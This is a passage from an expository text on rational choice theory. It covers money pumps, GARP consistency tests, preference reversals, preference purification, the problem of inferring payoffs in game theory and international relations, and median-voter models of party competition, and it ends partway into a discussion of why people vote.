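At the third offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. So at the second offer she is choosing between B and C, and she would take B. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between B and A minus a dollar, and she prefers A even after paying the dollar. She pays it, although she could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

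Gustafsson needs to assume only that she trusts herself not to make a mistake later as long as she has made none so far. If she could refuse the first two offers without making a mistake, she would take C at the third offer and could foresee this at the second, so refusing B would be a mistake after all. The same reasoning shows that refusing the first offer is also a mistake. If adding the same sum to every contract never changes her preferences, Gustafsson can lengthen the series of offers until she pays more than a million dollars to keep the job she already had.

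She could still escape by planning to refuse all three offers and sticking to the plan. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit such a person, but argues that rationality doesn't require sticking to a plan, because it applies to each action separately. Gustafsson similarly assumes that only the options still open to her should affect her choice. Anyone who thinks it rational to keep to a good plan will reject this assumption, and the money pump doesn't refute their view. But the plan requires her to refuse C at the third offer, when she prefers C to A and has nothing more to fear from the dean. Her cyclic preferences are harmless only because she doesn't act on them, and an economist who assumes that preferences guide choices can't describe her as having preferences she doesn't act on.

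People with intransitive preferences rarely meet someone like the dean, who would exploit them. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman object that such preferences may do no harm when there are no "bookmakers ready to take advantage". Gustafsson claims only that a person with these preferences would lose in some possible situation, which he takes as a symptom of a fault in the preferences. Similarly, a lock is defective if a burglar could open it, even if no burglar comes. But the possibility of a loss doesn't show that the person has actually lost anything. Fumagalli (2025) further claims, in *Standard rationality versus inclusive rationality*, that people who act on intransitive preferences often do end up worse off.

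The argument is weaker against people who can't compare some of their options. Suppose the academic can't rank A against B, or A with a dollar less against B. She may swap A for B, and then B for A with a dollar less, and end up worse off. But her preferences don't require either swap, and she can avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than what she has already given up. The money pump therefore shows only that she could lose money, whereas the academic with cyclic preferences had to. Gustafsson nevertheless thinks that money pumps support completeness as well as transitivity.

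### Consistency without aims

The money pump concerns preferences, whereas conditions such as alpha concern choices. Sen called the idea that choices can be consistent by themselves "essentially confused". If I assert something and also deny it, I contradict myself, whatever my reasons. But someone who takes coffee from one menu and tea from another has asserted nothing, so we can call her choices inconsistent only once we have some idea of what she is trying to do.

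His dinner guest who leaves the last apple is one example, and Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) discuss another in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*. A man asks a woman he met a few hours ago to have coffee with him, and she would rather do that than go home. When he adds that they could also smoke marijuana together, she goes home. This violates alpha, since she chooses going home from all three options but chooses coffee when the only alternative is going home. Most people would see nothing irrational in this, because she has learnt something about the man.

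Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish her case, in which the menu carries information, from cases in which what counts as a good choice depends on the menu. They take an example of the second kind from Luce and Raiffa, given here in pounds. An arbitrator must divide £10 between two people and gives them £5 each, so each gets £5 less than the most they could have had. It then turns out that the first person can't receive more than £5. The equal split is still available, but the first person would now give up nothing under it, while the second would still give up £5. So the arbitrator gives £2.50 to the first and £7.50 to the second, which leaves each £2.50 short of the most they could have had. These choices also violate alpha, but the arbitrator has a respectable reason for them.

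Treating the two equal splits as different options would restore consistency, as it did for Maurice's evenings at home. Bhattacharyya and colleagues work out a general way of doing this, but conclude that it does not undermine Sen's point.

The money pump is compatible with Sen's objection because it refers to an aim. The academic cares about money, or whatever else the dean takes as payment, and she gives some of it up for nothing. Justified this way, consistency is a means of not losing what one values, so the argument applies to a choice that breaks alpha only if the person loses something by it, and the woman who goes home does not.

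### How consistent people are

In 2014 the economists Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman published a test of 1,182 adults from a representative Dutch panel. In each of 25 online decisions, participants divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one, chosen at random with equal chances, would pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed between decisions, so each decision resembled a purchase of two goods at new prices. The average efficiency index was 0.881, about 12 per cent short of perfect consistency. Participants with an index one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. The economists interpreted the index as a measure of decision-making skill that also matters outside the experiment.

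Before we can say whether 0.881 is high, we need to know how people would do if they chose at random. The power of a test is its ability to catch such people. With one random purchase at each of her two sets of prices, Jill would have passed GARP eight times in nine. Suppose that she instead made ten random purchases at each set of prices. She would pass only if, at one of the two sets, none of her ten purchases fell on the third of the line that lies inside the other budget. The chance of this is

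$$2\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10} - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{20} \approx 0.034,$$

or about 3 in 100. Repeated choices on budgets that cross make a test hard to pass by luck.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested whether the skill carries over to everyday shopping. In the records of a supermarket chain in southern China, they found 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months. Of these, 1,055 came to a nearby store and made 22 decisions like those in the Dutch study. The researchers could then calculate two efficiency indexes for each person, one from the experiment and one from the two years of meat and vegetable purchases.

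| | Experiment | Supermarket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average efficiency index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| People with no violations | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Random choosers scoring above 0.9 | 1.5% | 6.2% |

Both tests had plenty of power, and people did much better than chance on both. But customers' consistency in the experiment was uncorrelated with their consistency at the meat counter. Three other measures of violations gave the same result.

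In a second experiment, 302 other customers divided money between two accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. Their scores on these tasks had correlations of 0.25 to 0.41, whereas supermarket scores for different foods or different years had correlations of at most 0.19. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may consist of several skills, as psychologists now think intelligence does. If so, the link with wealth in the Dutch study may come from abilities that help people in experiments, such as the reasoning skills that Chen and colleagues found to affect scores in theirs. In that case, we should be careful about treating the index as a measure of how well people run their lives.

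They also tried a stricter comparison. They kept each person's budgets, shuffled the person's own spending shares among them, and counted how often the shuffled record scored higher than the real one. By the usual statistical standard, 77 per cent of people in the experiment scored higher than their shuffled records, but only 23 per cent of people in the supermarket did. This doesn't prove that the other shoppers choose at random. Someone who spends roughly the same share of her budget on meat every month will get much the same score however we shuffle her record, and maximising one simple utility function, the product of the two quantities, leads to constant shares. For the same reason, a participant who puts 50 of her 100 tokens in each account every time, without looking at the exchange rates, never violates GARP.

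Crawford and Tian proved that adding goods makes a test weaker. They simulated random choosers facing prices that varied about as much as those paid by 2,100 households in Denver. With ten purchases, over 90 per cent pass once there are nine goods. Even with fifty purchases, 95 per cent pass when there are twenty goods. If the Dutch experiment had used twenty accounts instead of two, about 60 per cent of random choosers would have satisfied GARP.

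An economist can restore the test's power by grouping the goods, but this requires another assumption. With 24 goods and ten purchases, nearly every random chooser passes. If we assume that how a shopper ranks combinations within a group of four goods doesn't depend on the rest of her basket, at most 7 per cent pass. Chen and colleagues make this kind of assumption when they study meat and vegetables separately from other goods. A shopper whose meat and vegetable purchases violate GARP may have bought less meat in the months when fish was cheap.

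### Choices that depend on how one asks

The GARP experiments asked the same type of question throughout. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked about the same options in two ways. One of their pairs of bets was:

| | Win | Lose | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

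They asked 173 students to choose between the bets in six such pairs, and later to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot whenever they had chosen the safe bet, reversing their earlier preference.

Suppose a student would sell the long shot for $6 and the safe bet for $4, but would choose the safe bet over the long shot. If the prices reflect what the bets are worth to her, her preferences form a cycle. An experimenter could sell her the long shot for $6, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $4. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people setting a price start with the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the odds, while people choosing between bets focus more on the odds. In 1979 two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit the finding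 by using real-money bets and ruling out a list of other explanations, but the reversals persisted.

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) showed that people can be consistent about values they have only just made up. They presented 55 business students with six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked each student to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, say whether they would buy each product at that price, and then state the most they would pay. For each product, students with numbers in the upper half offered between 57 and 107 per cent more on average than those in the lower half. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball,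 and more for the better of two wines.

In a further experiment, the researchers asked some students whether they would listen to an unpleasant noise again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. They then asked every student for the lowest payment they would accept. Those who heard the higher figure wanted about 60 cents on average, and the others about 40. Both groups asked for more money to listen for longer. Ariely and his colleagues called this combination "coherent arbitrariness". A student could therefore pass a consistency test, but any lasting preferences we inferred from her answers would depend on her social security number.

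Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, asked the language model GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in decisions about risk, time, food and other people. Its choices were more consistent than those of human participants, with an average efficiency index above 0.997 in all four areas. But the scores shifted with the wording, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the tests used only two goods and few budgets. A model can also be consistent under each of two wordings and choose differently between them. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. They chose one of the options 4.3 per cent of the time in the first version and 68.8 per cent in the second. GARP only compares choices within one record, so passing it does not show that a stable utility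 function produced the answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain models' inconsistent choices between pairs of options, and rejected this for every model and data set it covered.

### The search for true preferences

In a 1990 experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had just been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with money. Thinking of the mug as something to lose rather than gain hardly seems a good reason to more than double its value, but that doesn't settle whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

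Many economists respond with preference purification, which means trying to identify the preferences people would have if they made no mistakes and using those to judge what is good for people. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden describe several versions in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. The most cautious comes from B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who separate the objects a person chooses among from "ancillary conditions", such as how a shop displays the objects, that affect her choice but should not matter to her welfare. They count only the preferences that stay the same when these conditions change.

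Suppose one person has both valuations of the mug. She prefers the mug to $2 and $10 to the mug whichever way we ask, so both preferences count. Whether she prefers the mug to $5 depends on how we ask, so we draw no conclusion. Bernheim and Rangel also propose discarding choices that people made when they couldn't attend properly, process the information or carry out their intentions. This may shrink the gap in some cases, but a student who has just received a mug understands her options as well as one who has not.

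A more ambitious approach is to model people's mistakes and correct for them. In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker considered a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers about risky treatments conflict. They suggested fitting prospect theory to the answers to estimate how far the patient distorts probabilities and overweights losses. The doctor then removes both distortions and chooses the treatment that ranks highest under the corrected preferences. This gives a definite answer, but it is the patient's own answer only if the patient had undistorted values to begin with.

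Infante and colleagues argue that nobody has given a reason to think that perfect reasoning would make a person's preferences consistent. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria puts at the front, and SuperReasoner, who feels as Joe does but has the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But if there is no correct rate for trading one against the other, his reasoning doesn't settle which to choose, and he makes no error by taking whichever catches his eye. If we insist that he form a fixed preference, he may have to pick one arbitrarily, and then it is hard to see in what sense Joe had that preference all along.

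Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two companies sell the same electricity at different prices, and a customer chooses the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, we can safely assume that she would rather pay less. But the tariffs can be ranked by price without relying on her judgement, and no comparable independent ranking exists for mugs or cakes.

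A famous case of someone correcting his own preferences supports them. The economist Maurice Allais had asked Leonard Savage to choose between gambles 1 and 2, and then between gambles 3 and 4. Savage, whose own theory required consistency across the two choices, picked 1 and 4. He later rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
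| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Within each pair, the last column makes no difference, and the other columns are the same for both pairs. So anyone who prefers 1 to 2 should prefer 3 to 4. Savage switched from 4 to 3 and felt that he had corrected an error. But he would have been just as consistent if he had kept 4 and switched from 1 to 2, because his theory rules out preferring both 1 and 4 but doesn't determine which preference to change.

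In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2022) defends purification without assuming that people have a perfect reasoner inside them. Infante and colleagues treat rational preferences as the product of a mental process, whereas Beck treats rationality as a matter of how a person's attitudes fit together, however they arose. He defines a person's purified preferences as those they would have if their attitudes met the requirements of rationality and were otherwise as close as possible to their actual ones.

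He illustrates this with an example from Hausman. A woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets them each time. She intends to stay healthy and believes that this means choosing fruit, yet she intends to have the cake. Changing only her intention to have the cake would make her attitudes fit together, so her purified preference is for fruit. This seems right, and it requires no claim about hidden mechanisms in her mind.

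It works because only one of her attitudes conflicts with the rest. The academic's preferences are harder to correct. If we reverse her preference for C over A, we get the ranking A, B, C. If we reverse her preference for A over B, we get B, C, A, and if we reverse her preference for B over C, we get C, A, B. Each correction changes one preference, and each ranks a different contract first. Beck acknowledges that several corrected versions of a person may be equally close to the real one. He also has to explain why preferences she doesn't actually have should matter to her welfare. He addresses both problems with a view that Hausman holds with Michael McPherson, on which preferences are evidence of what is good for people, but satisfying them is not itself what makes people better off. This answers the worry about hypothetical preferences, since they can be good evidence even if they belong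 to a version of her that doesn't exist. But if we use other evidence about her welfare to choose among the three rankings, that evidence settles which contract is best for her, and the requirement of consistency contributes little to the answer.

Rizzo and Whitman draw the opposite lesson and drop the demand for consistency. They hold that a reasonable person "will not, and should not, have complete and transitive preferences". People often discover what they want while choosing, and sorting out all one's preferences in advance can take more effort than it is worth. Conflicts between preferences can usually be resolved in more than one way. Their alternative, inclusive rationality, allows preferences to be unfinished, changeable and dependent on context.

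Fumagalli defends the standard conditions against them. He makes these points, among others:

- Violations become rarer when people have experience, time and incentives to learn.
- Completeness requires someone to rank only the options in the decision at hand, not everything she might ever face.
- People who notice that their choices are intransitive are often willing to revise them.
- Many supposed biases disappear when we describe the options properly. If owning a mug matters to someone, "keeping my mug" and "getting a mug" are different options.

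The point about completeness removes much of the effort that worries Rizzo and Whitman, since people don't have to sort out a lifetime's preferences to buy lunch. It doesn't help with the mug, where there are only two options and the answer still depends on how we ask. People's willingness to revise shows that they care about consistency, but Savage's case shows that they may care about it and still not know which preference to give up. Learning can also make people consistent without bringing them any closer to a preference they had before. Ariely's students, for example, were consistent about prices they had taken from their social security numbers.

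Fumagalli makes a stronger case against inclusive rationality, which Rizzo and Whitman propose in place of the standard conditions. They have not specified which patterns of choice it would count as irrational, so it is hard to test or to use in judging a policy. He concedes that satisfying the standard conditions does not guarantee good choices, since a person can be consistent and badly informed. But he argues that when we can't tell what someone values, adopting inclusive rationality wouldn't help us find out.

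## How models state preferences in advance

To infer a person's preferences, an economist needs to see that person turn down something they could have had. This is often impossible when the outcome depends on what several people do. Lake and Powell (1999), in *Strategic Choice and International Relations*, call such situations strategic, because each person's success depends on the others' actions, which each must try to anticipate. Game theorists describe a strategic situation by listing the players, the moves each can make, and each player's utility, called a payoff, at every possible outcome. They usually just assume the payoffs, as Lehtinen (2011) notes in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*.

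### Outcomes that nobody reaches

Suppose one firm has a market to itself and another is deciding whether to enter. If the second firm enters, the incumbent can share the market or start a price war. The payoffs are profits in millions of pounds, and the economist doesn't know the payoff marked $f$.

| | Newcomer | Incumbent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomer stays out | 0 | 10 |
| Newcomer enters, incumbent shares | 3 | 5 |
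| Newcomer enters, incumbent fights | −2 | $f$ |

The newcomer has to work out what the incumbent would do. If $f$ is 2, the incumbent would rather share, so the newcomer enters. If $f$ is 6, perhaps because a price war would scare rivals away from the incumbent's other markets, the incumbent would fight, so the newcomer stays out. There is no price war in either case, but $f$ still determines whether the newcomer enters.

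An economist who sees the newcomer enter and the incumbent share can infer that $f$ is at most 5, but not whether it is 4 or −40. The difference would matter if a stronger newcomer entered and sharing left the incumbent only 3. The incumbent would then fight if fighting was still worth 4, but share if it was worth 2.

The economist learns even less if the newcomer stays out. The newcomer may expect the incumbent to fight, and by staying out it never discovers whether it was right. Or its costs may be higher than the economist thinks, so that it would lose money even if the incumbent shared the market.

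Game theorists predict that players will reach an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player could do better by changing only his own. Lehtinen points out that an observer sees only the moves these plans lead to, but the theorist also needs payoffs for the other outcomes to show that the plans are an equilibrium.

Players also cannot choose on one another's behalf. Lehtinen takes an example from Hausman in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth. Darcy's payoff is 3 if she accepts, 2 if he says nothing and 1 if she refuses. Elizabeth's is 1 if she accepts, 2 if he says nothing and 3 if she refuses. She would refuse, so he says nothing. None of Darcy's choices could show that he prefers her accepting to her refusing, because that decision is hers.

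Rubinstein and Salant have a similar example, in which two players do best by making the same move. Suppose two friends both like café A better than café B, but would rather be together at either than apart. Each friend's choices can show that she wants to go wherever the other is going, but not that she prefers meeting at A to meeting at B, because she doesn't control where the other goes. So an economist who says the friends would be better off at A is relying on a preference that neither friend's choices in the game can reveal.

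### Whether choices could supply the payoffs

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, thought that games showed especially clearly what was wrong with revealed preference theory. He agreed with its defenders that economists should be able to test their theories, but thought they had mistaken this requirement for a ban on referring to people's subjective states. Lehtinen cites him for the further point that if the players' choices in a game defined its payoffs, the theorist would have to know how people play the game before writing it down, and would have nothing left to predict. To fill in $f$ this way, we would need to have seen the incumbent choose between fighting and sharing, which is the choice we wanted to use the game to predict.

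Players' beliefs make it even harder to infer their payoffs from their choices. An economist can check a commuter's beliefs about a bus against the timetable. But in a game, as *Philosophy of Game Theory* explains, each player judges how likely an outcome is by working out how the others will reason, given their payoffs. So the theorist needs the payoffs to derive the beliefs, but also needs the beliefs to infer the payoffs from a move.

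Ken Binmore defends revealed preference in games by considering choices outside them. He uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Adam and Eve each choose Dove or Hawk. Adam's payoffs are:

| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam plays Dove | 3 | 1 |
| Adam plays Hawk | 4 | 2 |

Adam and Eve each choose Hawk or Dove, and their payoffs are symmetric. Each does better with Hawk whatever the other does, though both would prefer two Doves to two Hawks. Binmore asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had chosen Dove. If he would choose Hawk, we write a larger number for Hawk in the Dove column. We then fill in the other column by asking what he would do if he knew that she had chosen Hawk. On this view, it is nonsense to say that Adam plays Hawk because it has the higher payoff, since we gave it the higher payoff because he would play it.

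Lehtinen replies that Adam doesn't know what Eve has chosen when he plays, so Binmore has asked about a different situation. Lehtinen accepts that we can interpret payoffs as the choices people would make in imaginary situations like this one. But we can't learn from this interpretation what those choices would be, so someone who writes down Adam's payoffs without putting him in those situations is still postulating the payoffs.

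Experimenters can put people in such situations, but to infer payoffs they need to make assumptions about how people reason. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. If people refuse small offers, their payoffs may include a dislike of unfairness, or they may not be maximising any payoff. We can measure the dislike if we assume that people play as game theory predicts, but as Lehtinen points out, we can't then use the same experiment to test that assumption.

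Ray and Zhou (2000), in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, apply the inferential method to whole games. They work out the conditions that observed outcomes must meet to fit an equilibrium in which each player's plan is best even at points that nobody reaches. According to Lehtinen, such tests require observations of the game with some moves removed. For example, suppose that the newcomer enters when a law forbids price wars, and stays out once the government repeals it. If both firms reason backwards and know each other's payoffs, the incumbent must prefer fighting to sharing. So we can sometimes infer how a player ranks an outcome that never happens, but we seldom observe a game both with and without a given move.

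### What a firm asks for and what it wants

Frieden (1999), in *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, a chapter of Lake and Powell's book, illustrates how we can infer the wrong preference from a move. A firm wants protection from foreign competitors. Its payoff is 2 from a quota (a limit on how much they can sell), 1 from a tariff (a tax on what they sell), and 0 from no protection. The government prefers free trade but also likes to please its constituents, so it would rather grant a tariff than turn the firm down. It dislikes quotas so much that it would rather turn the firm down than grant one.

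| The firm asks for | The government | The firm's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quota | refuses | 0 |
| A tariff | grants it | 1 |
| Nothing | does nothing | 0 |

The firm therefore asks for a tariff and gets it. Someone who saw only this might conclude that the firm likes tariffs best, because it asked for one, and that the government likes them best too, because it granted one. Both conclusions are wrong. (Frieden keeps the example simple by ruling out bluffing. In a more realistic version, asking for a quota might be a good way to get a tariff.)

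The firm prefers a quota to a tariff because it wants profit and a quota earns it more. Both measures raise prices in the protected market. Under a tariff, the government collects the extra money on imports, whereas under a quota, the foreign sellers keep it. If the firm gets a quota at home, its foreign rival will get one abroad, and the firm will then earn extra money in both markets. Frieden argues more generally that a strategy at one stage of an analysis can be a preference at the next. The firm seeks protection because it wants profit, prefers quotas because they are the most lucrative protection, and asks for a tariff because it can't get a quota. He recommends that we keep preferences fixed within each stage and state which stage we are analysing.

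Frieden thinks that confusion between strategies and preferences has held back the study of international relations. Many realists claim that states seek to maximise their power, and often add that competition between states forces them to. But if competition forces them to, then seeking power is a strategy, and realists haven't said what states want.

### Assuming, observing and deducing

Scholars who need a preference to put into a model can, according to Frieden, get it by assumption, observation or deduction.

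Assuming preferences is the easiest method, and Frieden thinks it works well in economics. Economists assume that all firms want profit, so if prices are higher where there are only a few sellers, they attribute this to the market rather than to the firms' goals. This is harder in international politics, because individuals, firms, states and international organisations have little reason to want similar things. Scholars disagree about what goal to assume even for states alone. States also deal with many issues at once, and no simple goal would help us understand both French cultural policy and American drug policy.

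Frieden accepts that assumptions can be useful when the issue is narrow. When countries negotiate over a debt, for example, we can safely assume that the borrower wants to repay less and the lender wants to recover more. In a nuclear crisis, a state might plausibly rank the outcomes from best to worst as winning without war, winning a war, losing without war and losing a war. But he argues that if an assumption "seems reasonable", some argument or evidence must make it so, and scholars should state it.

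Scholars who use observation infer the preferences of a government, party or interest group from what it has said and done. The difficulty, as with the firm's request for a tariff, is that words and actions may not reveal what an actor wants. In the 1930s German leaders made many offers of peace, and someone who believed them would have concluded that Germany was content with its borders. A government that wants a compromise may likewise talk tough to get a better one. Observation can also lead to circular reasoning. If we infer from America's bargaining positions that it prefers free trade, we can't then use this preference to explain the same positions.

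Frieden favours deduction, in which scholars derive preferences from an existing theory and facts they can observe independently. His deliberately crude example is a theory that firms want protection more as they become less profitable. If we know a firm's profits, we can predict its preference before we see what it asks for, and how that preference will change if its profits recover. Profits are easier to measure than preferences, and the prediction doesn't depend on the behaviour we want to explain.

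He acknowledges that deduced preferences are only as good as the theory behind them. Suppose that a steel mill in a country rich in capital is losing business to imports. In one theory of trade, people's interests depend on whether they own capital or work for a wage, so the mill's workers want protection and its owners want free trade. In another, workers and owners are tied to their industry, so both want protection. For many questions no theory exists, and a scholar has to invent one. Deducing a state's preferences requires a theory of how its political system combines citizens' wishes into one policy, as well as a theory of what each group of citizens wants.

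### Finding out why people acted

O'Mahoney (2015), in *Why Did They Do That?*, thinks Frieden is too sceptical about observation. We can't look into other people's minds, but no empirical claim is certain, and he sees no reason to treat evidence about people's reasons as uniquely bad. He describes Frieden as holding that preferences are essential to explanation but that scholars should not try to observe them. This is slightly unfair, because Frieden says observation may sometimes be the best method available and mentions archives and interviews as sources of more accurate information. In the example of the firm, board minutes might show that the managers wanted a quota and settled for a tariff. O'Mahoney warns, though, that people are not systematically more honest about their reasons in private.

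He makes a better objection to deduction, which he argues is really a type of assumption. Frieden derives a firm's trade preferences from the assumption that it wants to maximise profit, so we should trust the result only as far as we find that assumption plausible. Frieden admits that "something is always exogenous", meaning that we have to take some preference as given. Deduction still has an advantage over simply assuming that every firm wants protection, because its predictions can vary from firm to firm. But to test these predictions we need evidence of what firms want, which we can only get from observation.

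O'Mahoney also argues that when an assumed preference makes sense of an action, it is only a possible explanation. A leader who signs a ceasefire, for example, may want lasting peace, or she may want to rest her troops before attacking again. Either motive would make sense of her decision, so we need evidence to find out what her motive was. O'Mahoney thinks that working out what would follow from a possible motive is valuable and difficult.

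His main example is James Fearon's 1994 theory of audience costs. In this theory, a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down loses popularity at home, so she can make a threat credible by making it publicly. The theory solved several puzzles, including how democracies convince one another that they are serious. Later researchers checked whether leaders in actual crises thought this way. Marc Trachtenberg found that audience costs had not motivated behaviour in the cases he studied, and Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found "hardly any" evidence of this in crises since 1945. The theory had seemed plausible, and its users could have gone on applying it indefinitely if nobody had checked.

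### Interests that come with a position

Sometimes we may not need to know what is in anyone's head. O'Mahoney mentions research which found that civil wars last longer in mountainous countries, where rebels can hide. This holds whether the rebels are hiding to regroup or out of fear of arrest. John Ferejohn and the philosopher Debra Satz argued in 1994 that many successful rational choice explanations are of this type. Protevi (2016), in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, summarises their case, which is roughly this:

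- Some people and organisations are in positions where competition or scarcity leaves them very few ways to survive.
- Those that survive will behave as if they were pursuing whatever survival requires, although their actual beliefs and desires may vary.
- So we can assign them an interest on the basis of their position, without investigating their psychology.

Firms in competitive markets are the standard case. One manager may love money and another may love making good shoes, but neither will stay in business for long if the firm keeps losing money, so we could replace the managers and see the same behaviour. Satz and Ferejohn say the same about political parties, whose behaviour is much easier to predict than that of individual voters. They also cite James Scott's work on peasants at the edge of starvation, who avoid risk because one bad harvest could kill them.

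They don't deny that people have mental states that cause behaviour, but claim that the explanation in these cases doesn't depend on the details of those states. They accept the odd consequence that the theory of rational choice predicts best when people have least choice. They warn against treating its success in such cases as evidence about human psychology in general.

Frieden disagrees about firms, saying in a footnote that they prefer to maximise profit because their owners want money, not because competition forces them to. Under either account, a shoe factory with many competitors will seek profit, but the accounts differ on what a monopolist will do. If competition makes firms seek profit, a monopolist can pursue something else, such as prestige or a quiet life. If firms seek profit because their owners want money, we would expect a monopolist to seek it too, as long as the owners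 control the managers. A modeller who assigns a goal based on position therefore has to check how severe the competition is.

### Two parties and five voters

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs assumed that parties adopt policies only to win elections. Critics deny that this is true of real parties, but the assumption gives definite predictions.

Suppose that five voters have favourite policies at 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9 on a scale from left to right. Two parties each announce a position, and each voter supports the nearer party, or tosses a coin if they are equally near. The parties want only votes. A party at 3 beats a party anywhere else:

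- If the other party is to the right of 3, the voters at 1, 2 and 3 are all nearer to the party at 3.
- If the other party is to the left of 3, the voters at 3, 6 and 9 are all nearer to the party at 3.

So a party at 3 gets at least three votes unless its rival is there too. When both are at 3, each gets two and a half votes on average, and a party that moved away would get at most two. If either party is anywhere else, at least one of them can gain votes by moving to 3, so both end up there.

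The voter at 3 is the median voter, with as many voters to the left as to the right. The average position is 4.2, but a party at 4.2 would lose to one at 3 by three votes to two. If the voter at 9 moved to 90, the average would rise to 20.4, but the parties would not move.

Now suppose the parties care about policy rather than votes. The left party wants policy to be 1, the right party wants it to be 9, and each wants the winner's position to be as close as possible to its ideal. If they know where the voters stand, they still meet at 3. If the right party stood at 5, the left party could win from 1.1 and get almost what it wanted. To prevent this, the right party has to move closer to 3, and the left party has to do the same for the same reason. Once both are at 3, a party that moved towards its ideal would lose, and policy would still be 3.

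The prediction changes if the parties are also unsure where voters stand. Suppose that they know about the voters at 1, 2, 6 and 9, but the fifth voter could be anywhere between 2 and 6, with every position equally likely. The party that wins this voter wins the election. If the right party stands at 6, the left party's options include:

| Left party's position | Chance that it wins | Average policy after the election |
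| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3/8 | 4.125 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5/8 | 4.125 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 4.5 |

Moving towards the centre makes the left party more likely to win, but it gets less of what it wants when it does. Its average loss is lowest at 2. By the same reasoning, the right party's best reply to 2 is 6, so neither party would gain by moving. Less uncertainty about the fifth voter's position brings the parties closer together. If that voter could only be between 3 and 5, the parties would stand at 3 and 5.

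Uncertainty about where the fifth voter stands isn't enough to make the parties take different positions. If they want only votes, and that voter could be anywhere between 2 and 6, both parties choose 4, the middle of the range.

| | Parties want votes | Parties want policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They know where voters stand | Both at 3 | Both at 3 |
| They are unsure about the fifth voter | Both at 4 | One at 2, one at 6 |

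Donald Wittman and Randall Calvert developed models of policy-seeking parties in the 1970s and 1980s. In this example, someone who sees both parties at 3 can't tell whether they want votes or policy. If the rest of the model is right, positions of 2 and 6 show that the parties care about policy. But their ideal policies are 1 and 9, so, as with the firm that asked for a tariff, we would be wrong to infer that they proposed what they most wanted.

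## Whether thin models are empty and thick models false

Downs got definite predictions about parties by stating what they want. If he had assumed only that parties have consistent preferences, he could have explained any position afterwards by supposing that the party liked standing there. But because he stated a goal, he could be wrong about it. Critics of rational choice theory turn this into a dilemma:

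- If a model leaves people free to want anything, we can explain whatever they do by saying that they wanted to do it, so the model is empty.
- If a model specifies what people want, it makes predictions, and these often turn out to be false.
- Every model does one or the other.
- So rational choice models are either empty or often false.

The first premise isn't true of thin rationality in general. Thin rationality requires consistency, and a record of purchases can fail that requirement by violating GARP. This holds only if the economist doesn't split the options more finely whenever a conflict appears, which was Broome's worry. But testing GARP requires several choices by the same person, and political scientists often want to explain a single action by each of many people, such as whether they voted last Thursday. Some consistent ranking always fits a single action, because there is no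 other choice for it to conflict with.

Some defenders of rational choice readily concede that thin models are nearly empty. McCubbins and Thies (1996), in *Rationality and the Foundations of Positive Political Theory*, assume only that people make reasoned decisions in pursuit of pleasure and avoidance of pain. They treat even transitivity as optional, conclude that nearly all social scientists are rational choice theorists, and admit that the assumption by itself "buys us very little". In their view, critics really object to what economists add to it, above all the claim that people always choose wealth when it conflicts with other pleasures.

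### Why anyone votes

Suppose that Jill would be £10,000 better off if her party won the election, that her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, and that voting costs her £5 in time and bus fares. If $p$ is the chance, $B$ the benefit and $C$ the cost, then voting is worth

$$pB - C = 0.01 - 5 = -4.99.$$

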